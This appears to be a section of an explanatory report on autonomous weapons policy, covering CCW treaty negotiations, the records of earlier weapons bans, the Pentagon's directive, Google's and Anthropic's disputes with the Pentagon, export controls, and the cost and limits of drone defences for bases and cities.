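The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a treaty. Before the November conference, Peru's ambassador proposed that they negotiate a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

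The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia contended that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

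Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The decision gives treaty supporters a text to work on, but Russia and the United States can each still stop it from becoming binding. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

### Which proposed rules would stop a massacre

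In August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC also wants to restrict all other autonomous weapons. The table compares how these rules would affect a planned massacre and an accident.

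| Proposed rule | Planned massacre | Accident or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Little effect, since the planner wants a predictable one | Removes the most dangerous designs |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Makes suitable weapons harder to get | Spares people whom the software would misjudge |
| Use only where there are no civilians | The planner ignores it | Greatly reduces the harm |
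| Limits on area, duration and number of strikes | The planner ignores them or works within them | Limit how far a failure can spread |
| Supervision and a way to switch the weapon off | Little effect, since the planner doesn't want to stop | Lets people end a faulty attack |

Only the ban on weapons that target people would do much against someone planning a massacre. The ICRC notes that earlier bans on weapons used against people did not outlaw similar weapons used against objects, such as anti-vehicle mines. That precedent is less reassuring for drones. A person normally isn't heavy enough to set off an anti-vehicle mine, but a drone that targets trucks may differ from one that targets people mostly in its software. Inspectors could count drones and visit factories without learning what software an army plans to load onto the drones.

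A ban could still keep manufacturers from openly advertising AI weapons and exporting them in bulk. Russell credited the chemical weapons treaty's success to the same limits on manufacturers.

The proposals also don't cover most of the systems involved in the killings described so far. The ICRC's legal analysis excludes targeting support systems, and a drone with a human pilot isn't an autonomous weapon. Even if every government had obeyed these rules, the bombing in Gaza and the drone attacks in Kherson and Sudan would have changed little, so the rules would mainly be useful for preventing something worse.

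### What happened to earlier bans

| Ban | Members | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 193 states, but not Egypt, Israel, North Korea or South Sudan | Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared, but Syria used the weapons after joining |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | More than 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China | No confirmed use in battle |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | About 160 states, but not the United States, Russia, China or India | Members destroyed more than 50 million mines, but five European states left in 2025 and 2026 |

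The ban on blinding lasers has the best record. The ICRC credits this to states agreeing to the ban before any army had used the weapons in battle. States also didn't give up much, because an army that can shoot enemy soldiers gains little by blinding them, and the ban allows lasers for other purposes. States probably find it easiest to ban weapons they don't much want, so this ban's success doesn't show that they would give up a useful one.

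Autonomous weapons are now more like mines, which the ICRC calls rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States first restricted mines through the CCW in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most states found these rules inadequate and agreed on a full ban in 1997, outside the CCW and without the largest military powers. Casualties fell greatly over the following years. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. A ban on useful weapons can therefore save many lives in peacetime but start to fail when its members expect a war.

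Syria is a good test of whether a weapons ban can restrain a ruler who intends to kill civilians. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept some, and in April 2017 its air force killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. Bashar al-Assad's government continued to use chemical weapons after joining the treaty, but none of its later chemical attacks killed as many people as the one in 2013. Losing the stockpile is a plausible reason, though foreign pressure may have mattered as much. Checking software is harder than finding and removing tonnes of chemicals.

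### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last rewritten in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

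These are sensible precautions against a weapon that fails, but they do less against misuse, because the same department writes the rules, grants the exceptions and uses the weapons. The directive covers weapons, so it barely applies to software like Maven that only proposes targets. The directive could still slow down a junior officer or contractor who wanted to misuse a weapon, and the reviews would leave records for later investigators.

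### Google and Anthropic

Google's work on Project Maven became public in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir and other companies carried on the work, which later supported the bombing of Iran. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. That December, the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model.

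Google may have delayed Maven a little, but there is no public evidence of a lasting effect. Its refusal changed who did the work.

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to run Claude on classified networks, but not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend one of them.

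The United States began bombing Iran the day after Trump's order. Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven, because the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace it. Such a long transition suggests that an AI supplier has some power over an army that already depends on its product. But this power shrinks as rivals offer similar models, and several were already doing so.

Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on mass surveillance bears more on misuse, because it would hinder a government that wanted to find and crush its opponents. The limit on autonomous weapons rests largely on the company's view that today's models aren't reliable enough, which is a concern about accidents. Neither limit would have kept Claude out of the planning for Iran, where people approved the targets. To prevent a bombing like the one in Minab, a company would have to set standards for how carefully its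 customer checks each target, and it would need access to secret records to know whether the customer met them.

The military gained access to other models in both cases, so a refusal by one company seems to delay military use more than prevent it. Refusals by American companies also can't restrain a government that builds its own software. Refusing is still worthwhile if the company is the only good supplier, or if the dispute alerts a legislature that can pass a law.

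### Export controls on parts

Dual-use parts, such as chips, cameras and small engines, have both civilian and military uses. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of many of them to Russia and Iran, with limited success. When Ukrainian intelligence took apart an Iranian-made attack drone in 2022, it traced 40 of the 52 parts it examined to 13 American companies. Economists at the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Much of the trade had moved to sellers in other countries.

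By Ukraine's count, Russia launched roughly 11,000 long-range drones in 2024 and 54,000 in 2025. The controls may have slowed this growth, but they didn't stop it, and the drones at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia still ran on commercial computers.

Controls also raise prices, because buyers must pay middlemen. In the earlier worked example, doubling the price of a weapon from $1,000 to $2,000 would raise the cost of killing 1,000 civilians from $20 million to $40 million. A government could easily afford that, but some armed groups couldn't. Controls on explosives and complete military drones are probably more effective against such groups than controls on chips, because civilian industries don't buy explosives or military drones by the million. China has the most influence over the supply of small drones because it makes most of them and their parts. It has restricted some exports since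 2023, but both sides in Ukraine have kept relying on Chinese parts.

### How many drones defences stop

The best figures on drone defence come from the armies that run it. They like to report success and can't always tell whether they shot down a drone or it failed on its own. The table covers long-range attacks.

| Attack | Drones launched | Share stopped, according to the defender |
|---|---|---|
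| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | About 170 | All |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | More than 1,000 | More than 99% |
| Russia on Ukraine, 7 September 2025 | 810 | 92% |

The Ukrainian figure counts 747 drones that the air force shot down or electronically disabled. The rate was often lower that year, usually between 80% and 90%. Israel had large advantages because Iran's drones had to fly more than 1,000 kilometres, which took hours, and American and other allied aircraft helped shoot them down. Defenders have much less time when the drones come from nearby. No siren sounded before a Hezbollah drone from Lebanon hit an army base near Binyamina in October 2024 and killed four Israeli soldiers.

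In the worked example, defences this good would cut the deaths from 50,000 to 16,000 by stopping 92% of the weapons instead of 75%. But that attack involves 1 million weapons, more than a thousand times as many as Russia launched on 7 September, and nobody knows whether any defence could stop 92% of so many.

The defender's costs can be worked out with a simple formula:

cost of stopping one drone = price of a shot ÷ chance that it hits

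The prices in the next table are approximate, and the chances are assumptions.

| Interceptor | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per drone stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million |
| Iron Dome missile | $50,000 | 90% | $56,000 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 50% | $5,000 |

A long-range attack drone of the kind Russia uses costs around $35,000. Stopping it with a Patriot missile costs more than 100 times as much, so armies try to save Patriots for use against missiles. An interceptor drone can stop it for about $5,000, a seventh of the attack drone's price, which favours the defender. The defender loses that advantage against the $1,000 weapons in the worked example, because each interception would cost five times as much as the weapon. But $5,000 is still cheap if the weapon would otherwise kill someone. A rich country could afford 100,000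 such interceptions, at $500 million, but it would have to buy the interceptors and train their crews before the attack.

### Why cities are harder to protect than bases

A military base is easier to defend than a city because it is small and its defenders know which aircraft, fuel stores and barracks matter most. Suppose one defensive position can protect everything within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. That would cover an airfield of 10 square kilometres, but Kyiv, at about 840 square kilometres, would need at least 30 positions. Even if Kyiv were defended, an attacker who only wants to kill civilians could choose another city.

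Cities also limit what defenders can do. Guns and missiles drop debris on the people below, and jamming can disrupt civilian phones and navigation. Sheltering people is harder than on a base, where a commander can order everyone inside. City residents have to keep going out for food, work and medical care, and many have no shelter nearby.

Residents adapt, as people in Kherson did by listening for drones and staying indoors. Solid buildings provide some protection against small drones, so even a few minutes' warning could save many lives. Tents and thin-walled huts, like those in Sudan's camps for the displaced, protect people much less. Few armies outside the current wars have practised defending a whole city against small drones.

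Air defences also protect only the people their owners want to protect. In Haiti, the government was using the drones, and it would have controlled any defences against them.
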